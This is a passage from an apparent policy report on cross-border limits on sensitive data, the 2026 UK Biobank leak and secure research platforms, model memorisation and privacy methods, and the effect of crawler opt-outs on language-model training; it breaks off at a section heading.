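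In another example, an online gambling company uses an algorithm to pick out impulsive users for advertising, and the algorithm can reveal the personal identifiers it was trained on. If a subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm so that its parent can extract those identifiers, that counts as evasion. The rule also covers raw training data. A US company that runs self-driving cars may not sell the cars' bulk location records to a parent company in a country of concern for use in AI development.

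A developer can therefore sell a Chinese customer a model that has learned how blood pressure relates to heart disease, as long as the customer can't recover the patients' records from it. But the examples give no test for how easily records must be recoverable before selling the model becomes illegal, so developers have to measure this and use their own judgement. The examples also all involve a sale or a licence. A developer who publishes model weights for free might be outside the rule for the same reason as the unpaid co-authors, though NIH's separate limits on sharing generative models could still apply.

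### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the rule can face a civil fine of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators risk a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) describes enforcement as "active" but names no case brought by the Justice Department.

The Justice Department gave civil enforcement a low priority for the first 90 days if companies were making a good-faith effort to comply, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Data Security Program Task Force Update* (2025). Late that year, LexBlog (2025) reported that the first enforcement action it had predicted had not happened.

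The department had apparently still not brought a case by August 2026, when Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, urged it to do so. He wrote that the programme had "largely remained inert" since the department published guidance in April 2025. The department had estimated that running the programme would cost about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. Licata used to be deputy chief of the section responsible for the programme, so he has an interest in seeing it funded, but the missing budget and the lack of cases support his account.

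Private lawyers have been more active, although the rule gives individuals no right to sue. They rely instead on a federal wiretapping law, which generally allows someone to intercept a communication if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that this exception applies when the purpose is to send the data to a covered person. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these suits, against the advertising company Index Exchange, but it has not decided whether the company broke the rule.

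Licata also reports that companies are spending significant amounts on audits and tracking where their data go. The rule may therefore be reducing transfers without any prosecutions, though it is hard to tell by how much.

### How NIH covers federally funded research

The Data Security Program exempts transactions conducted under federal grants, which much of American genetics depends on. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research can hire a Chinese laboratory to work on the genomes as part of the project. If the grant paid only for the hospital's equipment, the exemption would not cover the contract with the laboratory.

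The exemption exists because the agency funding the research can set conditions suited to the project. A general ban could also hinder joint work on an outbreak. But if the agency sets no conditions, publicly funded data have less protection than private data.

NIH filled part of the gap four days before the rule took effect. From 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the six countries from all NIH controlled-access repositories, including dbGaP. Researchers in China also lost access to SEER, a collection of US cancer records that many of them had used to study survival.

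This ban is simpler and stricter than the Justice Department's rule because it covers any amount of data, whether or not anyone pays for it. Access depends on where a researcher's institution is, so an American professor at a university in Shanghai loses it while a Chinese postdoc in Houston keeps it.

NIH called the ban a "technical update" and cited no case in which a Chinese institution had misused the data. The best argument for the ban is that NIH can't easily check what happens on a server in Beijing, and Chinese law can require organisations to help the intelligence services, whatever they have promised in a data use agreement. But the ban treats a children's hospital with a perfect record the same as a military institute. A less drastic option would have been to let Chinese researchers work on a US platform without downloading the data, although they could still have learned things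 from the records.

Anyone with a sequencing machine can turn a blood sample into a genome, so NIH also restricted samples. In September NIH (2025) issued a policy that took effect on 24 October. Anyone who holds samples from US persons that were collected, stored or used with NIH money may not send them to a country of concern, directly or through someone else. There is no minimum number, and removing the donor's name makes no difference. The policy leaves out cell lines that were already publicly or commercially available, and it has exceptions for three situations:

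- A federal law or international agreement requires or authorises the transfer, or the transfer is necessary to comply with federal law.
- Only a laboratory in the country of concern has the necessary skill or equipment, the work can't wait, and the donor has consented.
- The donor asks for the transfer for their own diagnosis, prevention or treatment.

These measures still seem to leave a gap. An NIH-funded laboratory might keep genomes on its own server and email them to a co-author in China. The co-author would receive no samples and never log in to a repository, so neither the April ban nor the October policy clearly forbids this, though the terms of a particular grant could. NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy would close much of the gap by moving such data into controlled-access repositories.

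### China's controls

China has restricted exports of its citizens' genetic material since 1998, long before the United States did anything similar. Under regulations from 2019, foreign organisations may not collect or store human genetic material in China, or send it abroad. They have to work with a Chinese partner and usually need government approval.

China has a separate procedure for genetic data. A Chinese institution must notify the government and deposit a backup copy before giving such data to a foreign institution. Rules in force since July 2023 also require a security review in some cases, including when the data contain the genomes or exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins) of more than 500 people. The university in the example would need to pass this review to send 600 Chinese genomes to Boston, even if the collaboration were unpaid. China applies these rules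 to all foreigners, whereas the American rule applies only to a short list of adversaries.

China has relaxed some of its restrictions on human genetic resources. Its 2023 rules removed clinical records, medical images and protein data from the definition of those resources. In September 2024 the government began letting foreign-owned companies in Hainan and in the free-trade zones of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong develop gene therapies and genetic tests, which they had not been allowed to do before.

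Other personal data have also become easier to export. Since March 2024, a company has not needed a special procedure to send ordinary personal data about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year. For 100,000 to a million people, it needs a standard contract or a certificate. It needs a government security assessment for a million or more people, or for 10,000 or more if the data are sensitive, such as health records. Before the change, 100,000 people was enough to require an assessment. Companies still need an assessment to export "important data", a vague category for information that could affect national security or the economy. But they can now assume that their data are not in this category unless the authorities have told them otherwise or published a notice.

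China still tightly controls maps. Foreign companies can't survey the country on their own, and public maps must use a coordinate system that shifts locations by up to several hundred metres, so a GPS position plotted without conversion can appear on the wrong street. Since 2022 the government has treated smart cars' recording of road data as surveying, so foreign carmakers have to use a licensed Chinese firm.

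Rules from 2021 also cover car data. Video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates counts as important data, as does traffic information near military sites. A carmaker needs a security assessment to export either. In June 2025 the industry ministry published draft guidelines to clarify which vehicle data need an assessment.

In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let the company send its driving videos abroad and that the United States would not let it train its system in China. Tesla's engineers instead trained the system for Chinese roads on videos of Chinese streets they had found on the internet, which were much poorer than the footage from its own cars.

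### Health data leaving the European Union

The EU restricts transfers of personal data mainly according to how well the destination protects people's rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan or the United Kingdom. For most other destinations, the recipient has to accept a standard contract or offer another safeguard. The rules have no size threshold, so they apply even to a single patient's record. Truly anonymous data are exempt, whereas the American rule covers them once they pass its thresholds. A hospital in France could therefore be free to send a file of anonymised scans to China when a hospital in Ohio would not be.

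The GDPR can block transfers to friendly countries too. US federal agencies have generally been unable to sign the standard contracts because doing so would subject them to European courts. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a long-running NIH diabetes study. Transfers to China also face scrutiny. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data would be properly protected there.

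A newer law, the European Health Data Space, will make health records easier to use within the EU. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to national bodies for access to many kinds of records, including for training AI. Genomic data will be added in 2031. Users will have to analyse the data on secure platforms and will be able to download only anonymous results. Countries outside the EU will be able to apply to join from 2034 if they offer European researchers comparable access. EU members can set stricter limits on sending health data abroad.

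### American limits on Chinese cars

The United States has gone further with cars by restricting equipment that could collect data. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it without constant human supervision. From model year 2027, manufacturers may not sell passenger cars in the United States that contain such software from companies linked to China or Russia. The ban extends to communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the country, even if they build them there.

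This rule covers a route that the Data Security Program mostly misses, because a car could send recordings directly to its foreign maker without an American company selling anything. The Commerce Department also feared that a hostile government could interfere with cars remotely, regardless of who owns the recordings. The Chinese and American governments each worry about what the other country's cars might record, and both countries' rules have made it harder for foreign companies to train driving systems on their roads.

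### How strong is the security argument?

The public evidence is strongest for location data. According to Licata, the US military command for the Middle East confirmed in April 2026 that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. He calls this the first official confirmation that an enemy had targeted US forces with such data in a war zone. The statement he describes is a little weaker than that, because a threat report doesn't prove that the data led to an attack.

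Journalists have shown that location data from brokers can reveal the movements of people at military bases. In 2024 WIRED obtained location data from a US broker and found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. The records showed where people entered the base and where they went when off duty.

Other personal data are also easy to buy. In 2023, Duke University researchers posing as international buyers bought records on nearly 30,000 US service members for 12 to 32 cents each. The records included home addresses, health conditions and financial details, which a spy could use for blackmail. In disclosures to California for 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of these transfers may have been legal because they were below the thresholds,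 exempt or made before April.

The case for restriction is weaker for genomic data, which has the strictest limits. Licata writes that genomic data can help people build biological weapons, but gives no example. A weapon aimed at one nationality would be very hard to make, because most human genetic variation is within populations, not between them.

Identification is a more realistic danger. American police have caught murderers by comparing DNA from crime scenes with genealogy databases and finding the suspects' cousins. A foreign intelligence service could similarly take DNA from an undercover officer's coffee cup and look for relatives in a stolen or purchased database. If the officer has r detectable relatives, and the database contains a randomly chosen share f of the population, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

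P = 1 − (1 − f)ʳ

An American might have about 200 relatives who are third cousins or closer. The chance that a database includes at least one of them is about 1 in 17,000 if it holds 100 genomes from a population of 340 million, about 45% if it holds a million, and 98% if it covers 2% of the population. A single set of 100 genomes is almost useless for finding a given person's relatives. A low threshold could still stop an adversary from combining many small databases into a large one, but the rule only adds up transfers between the same two parties. An agency could buy 100 genomes from each of 10,000 American laboratories and stay within the rule, though such a plan is far-fetched.

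The rule also doesn't prevent theft. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. An adversary that can steal such files has less need to buy data, although buying is cheaper and less risky, and provides new location data every day. The rule also can't recover copies that went abroad legally. Chinese institutions with NIH approval could download genomes from dbGaP for years before the ban.

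The US rule partly covers resale through other countries. An American who sells bulk data to a French company must make the buyer promise not to resell the data to a country of concern, and must report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. But the seller can rarely see what the buyer does. The rule has a larger gap for outsourcing. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, a US genetic-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company that isn't a covered person. The cloud company then hires database managers who live in a country of concern. This is legal as long as the US company didn't set it up to evade the rule, even though a US cloud company could not employ the same people to do the same work.

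Finally, the rule does not cover data that anyone can already get from an open repository. The 1000 Genomes Project, an international effort to map human genetic variation, has published the genomes of more than 300 people sampled in the United States. The genomes come without medical records, which makes them less useful for research and for blackmail. A Chinese university can download all of them, which is more than twice the number that the rule bars the laboratory in the example from selling it.

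## How do secure research platforms work, and where do they fail?

Export rules depend on recipients keeping their promises once they have a copy of the data. A secure research platform, also called a trusted research environment, is meant to avoid relying on those promises by letting only results out. UK Biobank moved almost all its users to such a platform in 2024, but in April 2026 sellers on a Chinese shopping site were offering its participants' records.

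### The Five Safes

British platforms mostly follow a checklist called the Five Safes, which began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003 with four items. The government's 2026 guidance on human genomic data also builds on it (Progress Educational Trust, *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, 2026). UK Biobank says it follows the checklist too, but it interpreted two items unusually loosely. The table's right-hand column comes from a report that UK Biobank commissioned from its Oversight Committee after the breach (UK Biobank, 2026).

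| Item | Usual practice on a secure platform | UK Biobank before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Check who the researchers are and train them | Background and sanctions checks; compulsory platform training from 2024 |
| Safe projects | Approve a stated purpose | Health research in the public interest, usually for three years |
| Safe data | Remove names and unnecessary detail | No names, addresses or dates of birth; locations to the nearest kilometre at best, by default |
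| Safe settings | Keep the analysis inside a locked computing system | Until 2024, mostly a contract requiring researchers to protect their downloads |
| Safe outputs | Check every file before it leaves | Review researchers' publications |

Reviewing publications can show that a researcher strayed from the approved project, but only after the files have left the platform. Output checking means inspecting files before they leave. According to *Trust without safeguards*, a BMJ opinion article, British data services have separated access to data from the release of results for more than two decades, because researchers are not experts in what a table might disclose.

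### From application to checked output

Suppose an epidemiologist in Glasgow wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia. She passes a training course, her university signs a data use agreement, and a committee approves the project. The platform's staff then prepare a dataset with only the patients and variables she needs, and replace each patient's identifier with a code. She runs her analysis on a remote desktop that has statistical software but no internet connection.

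To take out results, a researcher puts them in a holding area, often called an airlock, where a trained checker looks for anything that could reveal a fact about one person. A table showing that two patients in a small district have dementia would probably fail. The checker also has to consider earlier releases. If one table gives 41 dementia cases among people aged 60 to 69 and another gives 40 among those aged 60 to 68, subtraction reveals that exactly one 69-year-old has dementia. Rounding both counts to the nearest five makes them 40 and hides the difference. A few averages from thousands of patients are normally safe, but a chart with a dot for each patient may not be.

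OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs with NHS England, is stricter. It covers the family doctors' records of most people in England. Our epidemiologist would never browse these records. She would write her program using made-up data with the same structure, then submit it to run on the real records in the data centres of the companies that supply doctors' software. OpenSAFELY publishes the code and a log of what has run. She can see summary results on a secure server, but two trained checkers must approve them before they are released. Small counts are removed and the rest are rounded.

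Someone who stole a researcher's OpenSAFELY password would find it much harder to take a table of patients than on a platform where users can open the records. The public log also makes a strange request more likely to attract attention. OpenSAFELY was fast enough for a 2020 study that linked the records of 17 million adults to about 11,000 Covid deaths. But a researcher who gets an odd result can't open a few records to see what went wrong, and the system suits structured medical records much better than brain scans.

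### How UK Biobank's data got out

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download de-identified data under a Material Transfer Agreement, which required them to delete their copies when their project ended. It built its Research Analysis Platform in 2020 because whole genomes were too large to download, and opened it to all approved researchers in 2021. Researchers could still download everything else. In mid-2024, UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data, with a few exemptions. By then it had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects.

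Some of these copies had already leaked. Journals often require scientists to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data with it to the code-sharing site GitHub. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that one such file listed the sex, month of birth, and dated hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, the newspaper's reporters found that person's record using only their birth month and year and details of a major operation, according to Geekweek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci*. In the second half of 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to remove data from GitHub.

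The match worked because few UK Biobank volunteers share a birth month, a sex and a particular operation. They were born over roughly 400 months, so dividing 400,000 people by month of birth and sex leaves groups of about 500. If one person in a hundred has had a given operation, about five candidates remain, and even a rough date for the operation is usually enough to identify the right one.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), replied that there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified". That is weak reassurance, because someone who secretly identified a volunteer would have no reason to announce it. Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that people in such datasets are often vulnerable and that UK Biobank had played down the exposure.

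The platform left researchers able to download new copies of the data, which it should have prevented. In 2024 UK Biobank marked its own files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers still needed to download their results. Someone could load a protected table, alter it and save it as a new file, which the platform would then treat as a result. UK Biobank relied on policy and training to prevent this, and nobody checked the files being taken out. The campaign group medConfidential had pointed out the apparent lack of output checking in March, in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026).

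On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records. Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of these three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

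The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data in one listing. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital reportedly did much the same with the data in another.

The third listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it matched a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset the Beijing investigators obtained while looking into the listing came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the four hospitals it had linked directly to the three listings, though it may reconsider two of the bans. UK Biobank depends heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it mostly can't verify.

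UK Biobank and the British government believe that nobody bought the data. The absence of recorded sales doesn't prove that no other copy exists, because Xianyu doesn't deliver files itself and a seller could have sent them through another service. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real participant data linked to the Tongji listing, which shows that the offer was genuine.

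### What the Oversight Committee found

The committee's main finding was that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data. It also found that executives told the board too late and took too long to contact participants. An outside risk expert hired by the committee noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, so it might never have known about them without the tip-off.

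UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until a check was in place. It was already buying an automated system, because it estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In the meantime, it kept the platform open with neither automated nor manual checks, which was a poor decision because it put half a million people's hospital diagnoses at risk.

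The committee made nine recommendations. UK Biobank should stop participants' records leaving the platform, first with manual checks and later with automated ones, and make sure researchers delete old downloads. It should also commission an outside security review, reassess its access procedures, set up its own security team, support research into re-identification and reconsider how much risk it will accept. Finally, it should report faster to the board and to participants.

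Old downloads will be the hardest to deal with. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data from finished projects, and about 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloads in April 2026. UK Biobank can audit an institution under the Material Transfer Agreement, but an audit can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a memory stick.

The committee is also too optimistic in saying that the incident "should no longer be possible" once output checks exist. These checks would stop someone exporting an obvious table, but not someone photographing the screen or disguising a small dataset as something else. In Nature, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* argues that remote access can't entirely prevent misuse by authorised users, and proposes an international agreement with real-time auditing and legal penalties.

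The report's more reassuring passages warrant some caution because all five committee members also sat on other UK Biobank committees, and the committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. But the report includes the main facts that reflect badly on UK Biobank, and most of the damaging numbers in this account come from it.

Most participants have stayed. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

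### The closure and the slow reopening

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say they could expect access again in early May. Collins told participants that the plan at that stage was to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. The government and UK Biobank then decided to check the files' contents, which took much longer to arrange.

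SC Media reports that the closure shut out more than 20,000 researchers. UK Biobank acknowledged "serious consequences" for them in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* (Collins) and promised not to charge for storage or interrupted jobs after 22 April. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funder milestones. But the committee counted only 97 enquiries about the incident by 7 May, in a service that normally receives about 750 a week on all subjects.

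Nobody appears to have measured how much working time was lost in total. If 20,000 researchers each lost a tenth of their time for six months, the total would be 1,000 years of work. The true figure could be much lower, since many of them had other projects or data they had already downloaded, but people whose whole doctorate depended on the platform could have lost much more than a tenth of their time.

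Over the summer, UK Biobank announced a phased reopening from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out the terms:

- Every project and its computing credits would be extended by six months.
- Researchers could analyse data but not download results at first. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027.
- Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, filed annual reports and deleted data from finished projects would get back in.

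In mid-September, users were still asking when the platform would reopen. According to Caixin (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. By then, the closure had used up the six months added to each project. SC Media reports that the relaunched platform will also require two-factor authentication and log people out after 15 minutes of inactivity, and that some researchers remain barred because they haven't removed participants' data from private code repositories.

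The reopening appears to be under way in December, but it isn't clear how many people have access. On 26 November, the University of Manchester invited users to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). UK Biobank has not been accepting new projects, though it aimed to reopen applications in late 2026. It has also paused new data releases and expects the next one in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

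Some researchers think this is an acceptable tradeoff. One researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the committee's plan for letting analysis continue on a trusted platform instead of treating every researcher as a risk. That is a good argument for reopening with output checks, but a less convincing one for closing the platform to everyone for six months. UK Biobank could perhaps have let researchers keep working without exporting anything, as it later planned to do, although the security review might still have required some interruption.

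### Why AI models are hard to check

Output checking works best on small tables that a person can read. A trained model might have 100 million weights, none of which means anything on its own, so a checker can't tell by looking at them whether they contain someone's medical history.

A trained model's weights have plenty of room for hidden data. A table recording whether each of 500,000 people has had each of 100 diseases needs 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. A model with 100 million weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes. In 2017 Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that someone could hide training data in a model's weights while the model still performed well. The file-size limit that UK Biobank first planned would be a poor defence, because a limit low enough to stop the table would also block many legitimate models.

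A model can also memorise records without anyone intending it. Storing the details of an unusual record may be the easiest way to reduce the prediction error on it during training. A 2025 study by Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights could hold 45 megabytes, several times the size of the disease table. But ordinary training doesn't use that capacity to copy one table. The study found that models memorise less of each example as the training set grows.

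Most direct evidence of memorisation comes from language models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating a large amount of text and picking out passages that looked memorised. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. But repetition makes memorisation much more likely, and that book is quoted all over the web, while a patient's record may appear in a training set only once.

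Tests on medical models are therefore more useful here. In 2025 Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model trained on de-identified hospital records and found that it was more likely to reveal information when the attacker already knew a lot about the patient. The extra harm is small if an attacker needs a dozen dated laboratory results to learn one more, but serious if a birth year and a rare diagnosis are enough to reveal an HIV infection. The risk has to be assessed for each model, and people with rare conditions may face a much higher risk than average.

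UK Biobank's committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. It wants an urgent review but doesn't recommend a ban. NIH has gone further with a March 2025 rule against sharing generative models, including their weights, with people who lack approval for the genomes used in training. Later that year it asked for comments on how researchers could develop and share such models responsibly, but it doesn't appear to have replaced the restriction since.

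NIH's caution is reasonable, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. But whether a model is generative is only a rough guide to whether it leaks. A support vector machine, an older kind of program that sorts records into categories, isn't generative, but it normally stores some of its training records in the model. A generative model trained with strong privacy protection could be much safer. British researchers have developed tools that attack a model before release to see whether it reveals who was in the training data. A successful attack is a good reason not to release the model, but a better attack might still succeed where these tools fail.

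Keeping the model on the platform avoids the problem of checking it, but then the platform has to supply the computing power. A common estimate for language models is

C = 6·N·D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations needed for training, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model reads. If each DNA letter is a token, the 490,640 UK Biobank genomes contain about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A small model with 100 million weights would need roughly 9 × 10²³ operations to read them once. One advanced AI chip doing 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 140 years. Most of those letters are the same in everyone, so a sensible developer would train only on the differences, which might take a few months on the same chip.

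Most secure platforms were built for statistics, and even some researchers who don't use large models struggle with them. When UK Biobank moved to its platform in 2024, imaging researchers objected that it lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank exempted about 200 institutions, which helped their research groups but put more copies of the data outside the platform.

### What the technical remedies can do

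Several methods reduce the exposure of sensitive data during model training. They protect against different people, so adding one to a platform doesn't necessarily fix its weakest point.

#### Federated learning

Federated learning is the method that AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies are using to train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals can do the same with patient records. After each has trained the model on its own patients, a coordinator averages the weights:

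w = Σ (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients, and n is the total across all hospitals. A hospital with 9,000 patients therefore has nine times as much influence as one with 1,000. The process repeats many times.

Federated learning works well when data is scattered and nobody can legally combine it. In 2022 a project with 71 sites trained a model on scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. The model was about a third better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. But every site needs suitable computers and has to label its scans in the same way, and sending the model's weights back and forth takes time.

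Federated learning doesn't stop a model from memorising its training data. The shared weights can leak that data, and researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that sites send. Cryptographic methods can hide each site's update from the coordinator, but the final model may still reveal a patient's data. Federated learning would also have done little for UK Biobank, because its records are already in one place.

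#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with memorisation directly. It limits how much one person's record can affect the finished model. For a training method M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results, the method must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 0.1, including a person changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%, leaving δ aside. With ε at 8, the limit is a factor of almost 3,000, which guarantees very little, although real attacks may do much worse than the formula allows.

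Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. The training program calculates how each record would adjust the weights and shrinks any adjustment that is too large. It then adds up the adjustments from a batch of records and adds random noise to the total. No single patient can affect the weights much, and the noise hides most of the effect that remains.

The noise also makes the model worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but said the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee covers only single passages of text, so a fact that appears in many passages gets less protection. A hospital would have to protect all of a patient's records together.

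Differential privacy has a more basic conflict with genetics research. It limits how much a few people can affect a result, but a researcher may be looking for a variant that only three patients carry. It therefore suits common patterns in very large datasets much better than rare diseases. More data helps because the same amount of noise matters less when it is spread over more people.

#### Confidential computing

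Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. Special processors keep the data encrypted in memory and let a remote user verify which program is running. A hospital could rent a cloud company's computers without letting the company's staff read its records. A developer could run a private model on those records without revealing the model's weights to the hospital.

Confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, usually slows large AI jobs only modestly, but it requires particular hardware and trust in the company that made it. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness if the suspected attacker is the cloud company, which has physical access to its own servers.

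An approved program can still export whatever its rules allow. According to the hospitals, the people who took UK Biobank's data used colleagues' accounts, and the platform let them save patients' records as results. They did not need to break encryption or bribe a technician at Amazon.

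## How much do language models lose when training data is withheld?

Researchers can measure the effect of withholding data by training two language models that differ only in whether their training data includes the withheld pages. So far, leaving out sites that block AI crawlers has made almost no difference to models' general knowledge. It seems to matter more in medicine, where a few publishers hold much of the text. However, all the controlled tests used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and withholding data may affect larger models more.

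### What a formula from 2022 predicts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that their errors roughly followed

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow.

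DeepMind's published constants fitted its own results badly, partly because its fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built using these findings, had 70 billion weights and read 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model like that, the formula gives

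L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Halving the data multiplies the last term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, which raises L by 0.022. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token falls from 13.9% to 13.6%. The increase is small relative to L as a whole, but developers can't reduce E. They could only improve the remaining 0.157, and halving the data raises that part by 14%.

A developer with half the data could compensate by training a bigger model. By the same formula, a model with 170 billion weights would match the original. Training it would take about 22% more computing power, and it would also cost more to run. With only a tenth of the data, no model could be large enough to make up the difference, because the data term grows by more than the whole size term.

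These numbers are rough. The standard error is about 5% of the estimated value for b, but over 60% for B. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed DeepMind's advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to more data was less than half that of the original formula, but it was barely better at the furthest point tested.

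The formula also leaves out much of what matters when someone withholds data. It treats a page of spam the same as a page of a medical textbook. It predicts average error on general text, which may hardly change when the training data loses an entire subject. It also covers only pretraining, but developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can improve its mathematics or programming without more web data.

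Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, disappeared from its download sites after complaints of infringement. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models trained without it predicted text less well. The paper suggests this is probably because professional authors' writing is better than most web text, but the comparison didn't test that explanation.

### Training without the sites that refuse crawlers

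Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They took FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages Common Crawl had copied before the restriction. This removed 8% of the tokens, which by the scaling formula should raise a Chinchilla-sized model's error by only about 0.002. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version.

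Across ten general tests, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the sites that withheld their data averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-choice test on which the first model did little better than guessing. Without Winogrande, the first model leads by 41.4% to 41.1%, but neither difference means much.

Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for another 4% of the tokens, and the average was still 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the news. The first round of filtering had reduced the proportion of documents that shared a long verbatim passage with a New York Times article only from 0.35% to 0.27%.

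The filtered model did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to fool it. It correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on all the data. Fan and colleagues interpret this as lost knowledge, but the gap is 14 questions and could easily be chance.

Researchers at the same Swiss universities have applied this filter to much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The researchers used the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to filter crawls going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

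On six tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Two of the six tests cover many languages, which probably helps Apertus, and it scored lower than both other models on ARC, a set of school science questions. The three models differ in far more than their treatment of opt-outs, so these scores can't isolate the effect of honoring them. But the scores are evidence that a developer can honor opt-outs and still build a competent model of this size.

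### Why medicine may lose more

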